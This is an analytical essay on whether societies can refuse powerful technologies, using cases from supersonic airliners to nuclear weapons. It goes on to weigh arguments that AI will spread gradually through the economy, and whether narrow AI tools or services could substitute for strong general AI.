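Supersonic airliners are weaker evidence that societies can refuse a technology than they first appear. In 1964 the American government flew jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test how residents would react to sonic booms, and about a quarter said they could not learn to live with them. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, after campaigns against its noise, cost and possible effect on the ozone layer. Two years later the aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land. The ban stood for more than fifty years, until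 President Trump ordered the regulator to repeal it in 2025.

Meanwhile Britain and France built their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, and flew passengers across the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a large ordinary jet, and only the two countries' national airlines bought it. The American ban shrank the market, but even without it, too few passengers may have been willing to pay so much to save a few hours.

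### Refusals by armies

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty that took effect in 1975 banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling them. Heninger notes that no country now openly has a programme. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its own weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992.

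The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and one of its main parties broke it for most of two decades. The other parties still did not return to large programmes. Sharpe suggests that restraint was fairly easy for them because biological weapons brought no direct economic gain and the major powers had more effective weapons. The case is therefore good evidence that states can keep to a ban while a rival cheats, provided that the rival gains little by cheating.

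Nuclear weapons are the failure of restraint that determinists cite most often. Barnett and colleagues, quoted by Drago, treat them as the true test of restraint because they are orders of magnitude more powerful than any alternative. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. American and British physicists later kept their findings secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a project too. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

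Governments have had more success in limiting the spread and size of nuclear weapons. By Maas's count, states began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The largest bomb ever set off is one the Soviet Union tested in 1961. A 1963 treaty ended most testing in the atmosphere, though Sharpe points out that the superpowers moved their tests underground and continued the arms race.

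### Did the refusals cost much?

The gradings in this table are rough, and several are open to dispute.

| Technology | Size of the advantage | Substitute | Immediate gain | Could others see cheating? | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | Other fertility treatments | No | Eventually | Funders and ethics boards in many countries |
| Recombinant DNA | Large | None for many uses | No | Partly, through publications | One small profession |
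| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, gas, oil, hydropower | No | Yes | Each country separately |
| Supersonic airliners | Small | Ordinary jets | Yes, once built | Yes | Each country separately |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Doubtful | Rarely | All major military powers |
| Nuclear weapons | Overwhelming | None, except an ally's weapons | Yes | Tests, but not early work | Every state able to build them |

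Barnett and colleagues could accept almost all of this. Only nuclear weapons offered the quick, unmatched advantage that they think defeats any ban. Recombinant DNA and cloning would have brought benefits only slowly, and supersonic airliners, biological weapons and nuclear power had substitutes. So none of the five successes contradicts their rule.

But the six cases don't confirm the rule either, because there are so few of them and the features tend to occur together. Nuclear weapons offered the largest advantage, had no good substitute and were useful immediately, and restraining them required agreement among bitter enemies. Any of these could explain why restraint failed. If the main reason was that Stalin and Truman could not trust each other, societies might be able to refuse a valuable technology when the leading states get on better.

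The covid vaccine trials are the best counterexample. In 2020, testing the vaccines faster would have brought an enormous benefit within months, and nothing else could have saved the same time. Korzekwa thinks challenge trials might have brought vaccination forward by more than a month. Yet nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. He attributes this partly to the incentives of regulators, who, like ethics boards, get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good.

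The determinist can answer that the benefit was spread across the whole public. Pfizer and Moderna would have earned little extra by selling vaccines a month or two earlier, and Korzekwa himself considers uncertainty about who could capture the value to be the biggest weakness of all three AI Impacts cases. This answer is more convincing for the companies than for governments, which were losing tax revenue and borrowing heavily every week of the pandemic. Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. Heninger notes that these vaccines were less effective, and Western regulators did not copy the two countries. So some governments turned down a large and immediate gain even while their rivals relaxed their rules. But a lead in economic growth would widen over time, unlike a month's lead on a vaccine.

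Geoengineering is less useful as a counterexample, despite the trillions at stake. Most of the benefit is decades away, and Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed it. He finds the lack of research harder to explain. Opponents object that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but they have also blocked the small experiments that might show whether it is.

### Which cases enter the record

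Maas believes the historical record understates restraint. People remember new weapons and broken treaties, while designs that were never built become obscure footnotes or disappear from the record. Historians who come across such designs may assume they could never have worked. Catalogues of simultaneous inventions also leave these designs out.

He is right about the bias, but other biases work in the opposite direction. AI Impacts found its candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, and then picked the promising ones to study. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. The list of broken bans that Barnett and colleagues compiled can't show this either, because it leaves out the bans that held.

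Several of Maas's cases also look less like refusals over a longer period. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network, but the internet reached Russia anyway. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, lost it, and returned about a century later. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency dropped a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". Research on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, may have lost decades because early funding and hardware suited a rival approach. In all four cases one organisation or one generation gave up something that others later built. They are evidence that people can influence when a technology arrives, which Barnett and colleagues don't deny.

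Other entries may have been abandoned because the technology was not good enough. In Project Westford, the United States put millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but communications satellites soon did the job better. Maas admits that such cases are hard to separate from deliberate restraint. He says that decision-makers thought the technology unworkable or redundant in some cases, and that political infighting or diplomatic bargaining stopped it in others. He found only a few cases where decision-makers acted out of genuine concern about risk, treaties or public opinion.

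Nuclear weapons are the only one of the six cases where historians have something close to a full list of attempts. If about ten of the 31 to 38 programmes produced a bomb, the success rate was between a quarter and a third. That is a much better record of restraint than the usual story of failure implies. However, nearly all the states that gave up did so after others had built the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, which also protected them. These decisions are useful evidence about whether strong AI would spread to every country, but they can't show that the leading countries would refuse to build it first.

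### How strong AI compares

Strong AI resembles nuclear weapons more than any of the successfully refused technologies in the size and speed of the gain it offers. It is uncertain whether weak AI could substitute for it. Maas observes that states found it easier to abandon technologies that needed many years of work before anyone could profit from them. AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it, so investors can earn money before strong AI exists. Korzekwa also expects that developers can capture the value of AI more easily than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering.

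Heninger replies that governments don't know that strong AI would deliver what its promoters promise, only that they promise it, as promoters of other technologies have done. This is a fair point, because decisions depend on the advantage people expect. But it was stronger when he wrote in 2023 than it is now that AI systems can work unaided for days.

Strong AI looks more like the successful cases in how easy it would be to detect cheating and get the necessary people to agree. Training the most capable systems takes a great deal of computing power, which is expensive and fairly easy to track. At several stages of its supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, so a few governments could control the supply. Heninger also thinks preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread. Innovation usually happens in a few cities that took decades to develop,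 and if regulators crush one of these clusters, it seldom moves abroad. Once a technology exists, however, other countries know that it works and can copy it.

This advantage could disappear. Researchers may learn to train strong AI with far less computing power, although Heninger expects this progress to slow if a long pause drives money and talent into other fields. Inspectors may also struggle to identify AI training. Korzekwa notes that anyone can tell fairly early that a company is building a nuclear plant, but a data centre training a new AI may look the same as one updating a search engine.

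A single failure would also matter more with strong AI than with nuclear power or biological weapons. A country that builds one reactor despite public opposition adds only the risk of that reactor, while a single strong AI could be copied as software and put to work across an economy. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons for years and gained little from them, but a state that secretly built strong AI might gain enough to make every other state abandon the ban. It could hide the AI during development, but probably not the economic growth that followed.

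Social norms might help, as they did with cloning, but they are easiest to establish while a field is small. The taboo on geoengineering research weakened in 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. AI already has many researchers who have built careers on it. Korzekwa thinks accidents can turn the public against a technology for decades, and opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima. But nobody can plan on an accident that changes public opinion without doing irreparable damage.

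Fear of the technology itself could also change the incentives. Grace illustrates this with a game between two players. Building AI costs a player one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. With no other risk, each player does better by building whatever the other does. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is some chance *p* of a catastrophe in which both lose ten units. A player who builds alone can expect to gain

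10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1 = 9 − 20*p*

which is negative if *p* is above 45%. Above that level, neither player has a reason to build as long as the other holds back.

Few people think the risk is that high. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5% to 10%. But she invented the payoffs, and they make extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction were ten times as bad as losing, the threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%, which is within the surveys' range. Restraint would then be in each player's interest, but only if each trusted the other. A player who was certain the other would build should build too unless *p* were above 90%, because they would face the same catastrophe if they held back, and would also lose the race if it didn't happen.

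Heninger says most of the evidence is for worldwide pauses of about fifty years, so it is useful for judging a pause of a century but not one of a millennium. Matthew Barnett, before he co-founded Mechanize, argued that steadily tightening regulation might hold back AI research for fifty years, but that a 1,000-year pause would need something more drastic, perhaps a worldwide police state. Heninger doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation, since either survives only if each generation persuades the next to keep it.

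## The case that weak AI will change the economy gradually

Firms that adopt a technology can still delay its effects by taking a long time to learn how to use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect this to happen with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, however quickly the models improve. They use "normal" to mean a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think such a tool can still have profound effects.

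Their position is partly advice. They reject technological determinism, and they think people will have many chances to choose how to use AI because it takes a long time to move from the laboratory to the workplace.

### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide this process into four stages and expect something to slow each one. The table draws on slides Narayanan prepared for a World Bank conference.

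| Stage | What happens | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop more capable methods, such as large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | Capable systems are often unreliable, and improving them takes real use |
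| Early adoption | People and firms start using the products | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Firms, laws and norms change to suit the technology | Economic statistics | Organisations and institutions change slowly |

Turning a method into a product can take far longer than inventing it. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which supplied better data. But that loop took over two decades because a car that is still learning can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lot of ordinary work to have the same problem in a milder form. Mistakes cost money, and much of what an employee needs to know is known by colleagues but not written down, so a model can't learn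 it in advance.

Organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Organisations have reason to be cautious. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor suspected an infection.

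Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could automate a large part of the economy all at once. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. This describes the likely effects of weak AI well, but it is less convincing for strong AI, which by definition could do nearly all the new work too.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed the argument in their newsletter. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, separates deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which is its spread into actual use. A company can deploy a model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but few of them may use it for anything important. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, under 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Narayanan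 and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't the bottleneck. They also cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

In the guide, they call the core of their thesis almost tautological. They are right that a long chain of causes connects a better model to a richer economy, and few of their opponents would deny it. Their controversial claim is that this chain takes decades, and their evidence for it is mainly historical. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

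### Electricity in the factory

Their main precedent is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David turned to it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) because computers were spreading while measured productivity grew disappointingly slowly. In an earlier, longer version, David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos, which generate electricity, could be seen "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

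A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long iron shafts, and belts running from the shafts drove the machines. According to History News Network, owners stacked the floors around the engine and arranged the machines by how close they had to be to it, even if half-finished goods then had to travel back and forth. All the belts ran at the same speed.

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. At first, factory owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. They saved some fuel, but productivity barely improved. Some then split the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft.

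The large gains came with "unit drive", a separate motor on every machine. Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, explains that without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them. Workers could also start and stop their own machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930. He found that electric drive saved energy, but its greater benefit was that manufacturers got more output from the same labour and capital.

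In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half. Quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David says the delay was largely because it didn't pay to replace old factories that still worked. If factories last 40 years and owners rebuild them only when they wear out, half of the old ones will still be running after 20 years, even if every owner knows that the new design is better.

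Total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew about five percentage points a year faster in American manufacturing in the 1920s than in the 1910s. David calculated that the spread of electric motors accounts statistically for about half of this acceleration. The calculation can't separate the effect of the motors from that of the new buildings and production lines that came with them, but David thought the gains came from the combination.

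Electrification shows that a firm can buy a powerful technology and gain little until it reorganises. It is weaker evidence that reorganisation will take 40 years this time, because a law firm or an insurer can change how it handles documents without waiting for a building to wear out. AI can also help with the reorganisation, since it can already write software and draft procedures, whereas an electric motor couldn't help anyone plan a new factory. Nearly every factory did eventually electrify, so a technology can spread gradually and still be almost impossible for firms to refuse.

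### Why productivity can fall first

Statistics can make a delay look worse than it is. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have described a "productivity J-curve", in which a valuable new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. To use the technology well, a firm has to redesign its work and retrain its staff. Statisticians mostly don't count this spending as investment, even though it pays off later.

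Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For two years, five of them stop making goods and work on redesigning the firm's methods. The firm loses 10 units of output, and afterwards the better methods add 2 units a year, an annual return of 20%.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers on the redesign | Measured output | Output if the redesign counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
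| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 4 and after | 100 | 0 | 102 | 102 |

The firm employs 100 people throughout, so its measured productivity falls by 5% in the second year and ends up 2% above where it started. Both changes are misleading. The five workers were still producing something valuable when measured productivity fell. If 20% is the normal return on capital, the two extra units are just what an investment of 10 should earn, and a statistician who counted the redesign as capital would find that total factor productivity never changed.

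This makes poor productivity figures hard to interpret. A firm investing heavily in new methods and a firm wasting money on useless software will look the same for several years. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain weak results therefore needs separate evidence that firms are making the hidden investment.

### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's original figures came from a survey of American adults in August 2024. About 40% had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. By the survey's estimate, this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used it. Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years, while personal computers reached 20% within three. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and the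 comparison doesn't account for how many hours people spent using either.

AI agents have become much more capable since then, so later evidence matters more. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the economic evidence on AI in the United States in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They work at the Federal Reserve but don't speak for it, and they completed most of their analysis in June 2026. They found that adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs were small and mixed. Productivity growth had risen in recent years, but mostly before generative AI spread, so they attribute the rise mainly to other causes. They still think large and lasting productivity gains are likely.

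The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of firms. Its sample of about 1.2 million businesses is split into groups, which it surveys in turn every two weeks. The share of firms that had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in September 2023 to between 9% and 10% two years later. The bureau then changed the question to cover AI in any business function, and the share jumped to nearly a fifth. Much of that jump came from the new wording, so joining the two series would exaggerate how fast AI spread. The headline figure also counts all firms equally, regardless of size. This understates the share of people who work at firms that use AI, because larger firms are more likely to use it. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, found this pattern in data on firms from 15 countries, and showed that differences in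 industry between large and small firms don't fully explain it.

In 2025, 20.2% of firms used AI in the countries that reported data to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries (OECD, 2026). About 41% of employed people and three-quarters of students used generative AI.

By the time of the OECD's December 2026 economic outlook, more people were using AI, but few used it daily for work. Common Dreams' *'A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario'* quotes the outlook's finding that between 60% and 75% of adults in most OECD and G20 countries use AI at least occasionally, but "less than 10% of individuals use generative AI for work on a daily basis". If "individuals" means all adults, the figure includes pensioners and others without jobs. With about 60% of adults in work, a tenth of all adults would be about a sixth of workers, which is a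 sizeable minority but still far from a reorganised economy.

The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, said that most firms using AI had not reorganised their processes around it, according to The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock*. The OECD's outlook estimates that wider and more intensive use of AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth (Xinhua, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*, 2026). Even the top of that range would fall far short of an industrial revolution.

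In another OECD survey, the share of firms using AI depends heavily on what counts as use. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, which was not designed to be representative. EntNerd's *OECD Study* reports that 61% of the firms used at least one application with AI in it, but that 76% of these were "novices" who used simple tools for isolated purposes. Only about 15% of the firms surveyed therefore used AI more extensively.

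Few employers say AI has played a major part in cutting staff. The OECD surveyed employers and workers in 14 countries in 2026. Its paper *The employment impact of AI* finds no sign of widespread job losses, though the risk seems greater for people early in their careers. Employers' accounts are imperfect evidence, since a manager may not know whether the firm would have hired more people without AI.

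These results fit the gradual view, but they don't fit the J-curve very well. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* lists the need for complementary investments among the reasons gains on particular tasks don't show up in national statistics. But if most firms have not reorganised, they can't have spent much on doing so, and the hidden investment is probably still too small to conceal a large gain. American productivity growth hasn't dipped either. Most firms seem to be where factories were when they had replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts. Some may be spending heavily on training and data without changing their processes, which the surveys could easily miss.

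### An AI that works like a new employee

Perhaps firms use AI so little because it still can't do enough. On this explanation, they gain little today because they have to cut jobs into pieces that a model can handle and then check what it produces. A company that hires an accountant gives her a desk, a login and a manager without redesigning itself around her. She learns the rest from colleagues, asks when she is unsure and catches most of her own mistakes. American employers hire about five million people in a typical month, and an AI able to work like a new employee could fit into the arrangements they already have, so it would require far less reorganisation than today's AI does.

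*AI is not normal technology*, a reply published on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that an AI trained to be a superhuman programmer would also acquire general skills, such as planning and managing its own work, and would then need little feedback to become good at other jobs. The history of electricity is no evidence against this possibility, because electric motors couldn't learn jobs.

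In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asked Narayanan a similar question about what would happen if models could learn skills where data is plentiful and transfer them to other work. Currently, a product that books travel needs a lot of training on booking travel. Narayanan thinks that models can learn to handle unusual cases, but that they will often have to do so on real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast they learn.

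He may be right, but people also learn their jobs inside real organisations, and most become useful within months. Learning at work would delay AI by decades only if AI were much worse at it than people are. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor observed that the leading kind of model at the time could not learn new skills from experience without further training, and called this an open research problem. That supports their forecast for such models, but it also means that some of the delay comes from what the models can't do, which is part of the objection.

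Their better answer is that law and responsibility limit how far AI can replace people. They point out that however able an AI is, it can't replace a medical researcher unless people allow it to run large experiments on patients. Similarly, a hospital that employs a doctor knows who holds the licence and who answers for a mistake, but an equally skilled AI would leave both questions open. Greater ability won't remove these limits by itself. But they apply much less to bookkeeping or advertising, so strong AI could still spread quickly through a large part of the economy.

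### Telling the two explanations apart

Both explanations predict wide but shallow use, so more surveys of how many people use AI won't distinguish between them. The explanations also overlap, because an unreliable system needs more checking, and firms have to reorganise partly to do that checking.

The release of a better model would allow a cleaner test of whether the model's ability or the firm's organisation limits how much work firms hand over to AI. Researchers could randomly assign some teams to reorganise around the new model and others to use it without changing their procedures. The assignment has to be random because well-run firms are more likely to reorganise and would probably have done better anyway. Ability was the main limit if the teams that kept their procedures hand over much more work within weeks, whereas organisation was the main limit if they hand over little more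 while the reorganised teams gain a great deal. Calvino and colleagues found that firms with more skills and earlier investment in digital technology are more likely to use advanced technologies. This favours the organisational explanation, because firms with fewer skilled staff can buy the same models, but it doesn't show that skills cause the difference.

If established habits are the main obstacle to using AI, new firms and self-employed people should already be getting much more from it than older firms in the same trade. A company founded in 2026 has no old procedures to replace, and a freelance translator has no colleagues to reorganise. If new firms and self-employed people also use AI for only a few hours a week, the more likely explanation is that the models can't do the rest of the work.

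The most direct measure would be how long a firm takes to get an AI doing a whole job as well as a competent new recruit, and how that time changes from one generation of models to the next. Hong's tests, in which no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, suggest that ability is still a serious limit. In radiology, the limit seems to be something else. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and he doubts that this is because radiologists still beat AI at any known ability. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, so a test that compares only how well people and machines read scans can't show whether a machine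 could do the job.

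## Whether weak AI could take the place of strong AI

A hospital may never need a machine that can do a radiologist's whole job. It could buy one system that reads scans and another that drafts reports, and keep a doctor for everything else. If most employers did the same, weak AI might take the place of strong AI.

Weak AI could take the place of strong AI in two ways. Specialised systems might together do so much of the work that the economy goes through an industrial revolution, even though no single system could do most jobs. Or weak AI might give people enough of what they want that demand for strong AI falls, or that a country could ban strong AI without much hardship. In that case, the economy might avoid an industrial revolution.

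### An economy of specialised services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gave the fullest account of how specialised systems could add up to something much larger. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, rather than as the commonly pictured single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites its own code. LessWrong explains that a service, in Drexler's sense, does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. A translation service, for example, takes in one text, produces another and stops. Translating well may require a lot of knowledge of history or chemistry, but it doesn't require planning anything beyond the translation.

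Developers can combine narrow services into broader ones, and some services only coordinate others. Drexler compared this with a company, where chemists, accountants and engineers learn separately and a manager needs only a little of what each knows. Some neural networks already divided their work in a similar way. In a translation system from 2017, one component passed each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. The small networks all had the same design at first and specialised during training.

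He also proposed a way to find the right service for each task. Similar tasks would lie close together on a map, and each service would cover an area of it. A request would go to the nearest suitable service or, if no service covered it, to one that develops new services. That service would work out what the customer wants, ask about anything unclear, build and test a system, and improve it once people were using it. The first customer would have to wait and pay for the training, but later ones could use the finished service immediately.

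People can automate these development steps one at a time, and each step they automate speeds up the rest. AI would then improve AI without any system modifying itself. Drexler concluded that self-modifying agents "offer no compelling value", because a collection of services that could develop new services would do everything such an agent could. Companies could also build the services by extending ordinary engineering, but he thought the agent would need a conceptual breakthrough.

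Whether AI is strong depends on the work it can do, not on how many programs it consists of. Drexler wrote that the "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" means in effect the same as the "general" in "artificial general intelligence". A complete set of services would therefore be strong AI in a different form. The form could matter a great deal for safety, since people can test separate components and have them check one another. It would matter much less to workers who lost their jobs to many services instead of one system. Drexler also saw no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents. He thought people would probably build the agents too unless someone prevented it, because good services would make them easier to build.

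An incomplete set of services would be weak AI, but it could still have large effects. Suppose the economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, AI does a share *a* of them at almost no cost, and workers move to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − *a*) times as much labour, and output can rise by the same factor. Output doubles if AI does half the tasks and rises tenfold if it does 90%. A tenfold rise spread over 20 years adds about 12% a year to growth, which would look like an industrial revolution while it lasted. Spread over 50 years, it adds less than 5% a year. These figures are generous because they assume that workers can retrain and that energy, materials and machines never run short.

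An economy that had automated 90% of its tasks might not stay at that level for long. Everyone with a job would be working on the other 10%, so nearly all the remaining savings on wages would come from automating those tasks. Developers would have a strong reason to do so, unless the law or customers insisted on people. A collection of AI services is therefore more likely to lead to strong AI than to remain an alternative to it.

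Large language models have developed differently from what Drexler expected. One general model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and he has accepted that this weakens his claim that general systems would be harder to build than collections of services. He still thinks specialisation will win. In June 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". His later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity", which people can direct through structured workflows without autonomous agents. Current practice partly fits this view. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 divided the work on its operating system among subordinate agents, much as Drexler described, but it also ran for days and chose many of its own steps.

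### Proposals to build tools

Several writers want weak AI to make strong AI unnecessary. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let companies develop one or two of these properties but not all three together. Sharpe gives the examples of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous, self-driving cars, which are intelligent and autonomous, and language models, which he classed as intelligent and general but not autonomous. His view of language models was reasonable when he wrote, but companies have since built agents on those models. Aguirre's proposal would now require them to give up or limit something they already sell.

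Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025. One part would develop theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals of its own and would take no actions. Bengio hopes that it would speed up research. He also hopes it could supervise agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. Using it for research could reduce the need for strong AI, but using it to supervise agents might increase demand for strong AI, because people would buy more agents if they were safer.

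Economists have made a separate case for AI that complements workers. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson imagined that someone in ancient Greece had automated every task of the time. The Greeks would have had plenty of pottery, clothes and leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. He argued that most of the gains since then have come from doing new things, and that workers keep the bargaining power to claim a share when machines complement them. Brynjolfsson and others think firms automate too much, partly because of tax. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that in the late 2010s the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, but equipment and software at about 5%.

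If they are right, some of the demand for strong AI depends on the tax code, which governments can change. But a fairer tax would determine whether employers chose people or machines only where the two cost roughly the same. It would not save a job that a machine could do for a tenth of the wage. The Greek example also isn't evidence against strong AI, which could presumably invent new things as well as take over existing work.

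Drago thinks the market itself could favour tools. Workers who feared for their jobs would pay for AI that helped them compete, and there are far more workers than companies. With more customers and quicker feedback, the makers of these tools could improve them faster and cut their cost, as happened with solar panels. He warns that this can work only while ordinary people have money to spend, so he wants developers to start before automation goes too far. His argument has two weaknesses. Assistants and agents mostly run on the same models, so a company can use what it learns from selling assistants to build better agents. And employers usually decide who or what does a job, however good the worker's own tools are.

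Tools could still make it easier for a country to do without strong AI. If they raised its growth from 3% to 6% a year while countries with strong AI grew at 10%, its economy would take about 19 years, instead of 11, to halve relative to theirs. The extra time could be valuable, but the country would still fall behind. Tools would remove the pressure to adopt strong AI only if they brought growth close to what strong AI could achieve.

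Whether weak AI could take the place of strong AI depends largely on why people want strong AI. A patient wants a cure and doesn't care whether a general agent or a narrow program found it, so weak AI could fully meet that demand. An employer who wants to stop paying wages can't get that from a tool that needs a worker to use it.

### One person per room

Barnett and colleagues make this objection with the example of cleaning rooms. One could give a cleaner a better vacuum or a robotic arm, or build a robot that cleans the room alone. The cleaner has to be in the room to use the equipment, however good it is.

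Suppose a cleaner takes an hour to clean a room, and a new tool doubles her speed. With the tool, 500 cleaners can clean 1,000 rooms an hour. If a robot takes an hour per room, 1,000 robots can clean as many without any cleaners. To clean another 1,000 rooms an hour, a company using the tool has to find 500 more people, while a company using robots only has to buy more robots.

This doesn't mean that robots are always cheaper. If the cleaner earns $20 an hour and the tool costs $2 an hour, each room costs $11, so the robot is cheaper only if it costs less than $11 an hour. If the tool made her ten times as fast, the robot would have to cost less than $2.20. The argument is stronger when applied to growth, because with a fixed number of workers, output can grow only as fast as the tools improve. For output to grow by 10% a year, tools would have to double what each worker produces about every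 seven years. If that continued until one cleaner supervised 1,000 machines, the machines would be doing nearly all the work, and it would be hard to call them tools.

Real assistants have been much less powerful so far. In the best-known workplace trial, by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, software that suggested replies to customer-service staff helped them solve about 15% more problems per hour.

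*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, makes a related argument about speed. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

times as fast. However large *k* becomes, this can never exceed 1/*h*. If human approval takes up half the time in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. The better the software gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person.

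Gwern adds that people may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, the person chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, including clicking on the wrong square. Supervisors who rarely have to intervene also lose the skill to do so.

The limit of 1/*h* applies only if the software has to wait for the person. A supervisor can avoid it by checking a sample of the work afterwards, or by setting the goals and leaving the steps to the machine. Drexler also thought that speed matters much less for strategic decisions, where more is at stake and people have time to judge the advice they get. A general may need software to intercept a missile within seconds, but he can take days to decide whether to start a war. The argument is therefore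 strong for fast, repetitive work but weaker for the decisions that people most want to keep for themselves.

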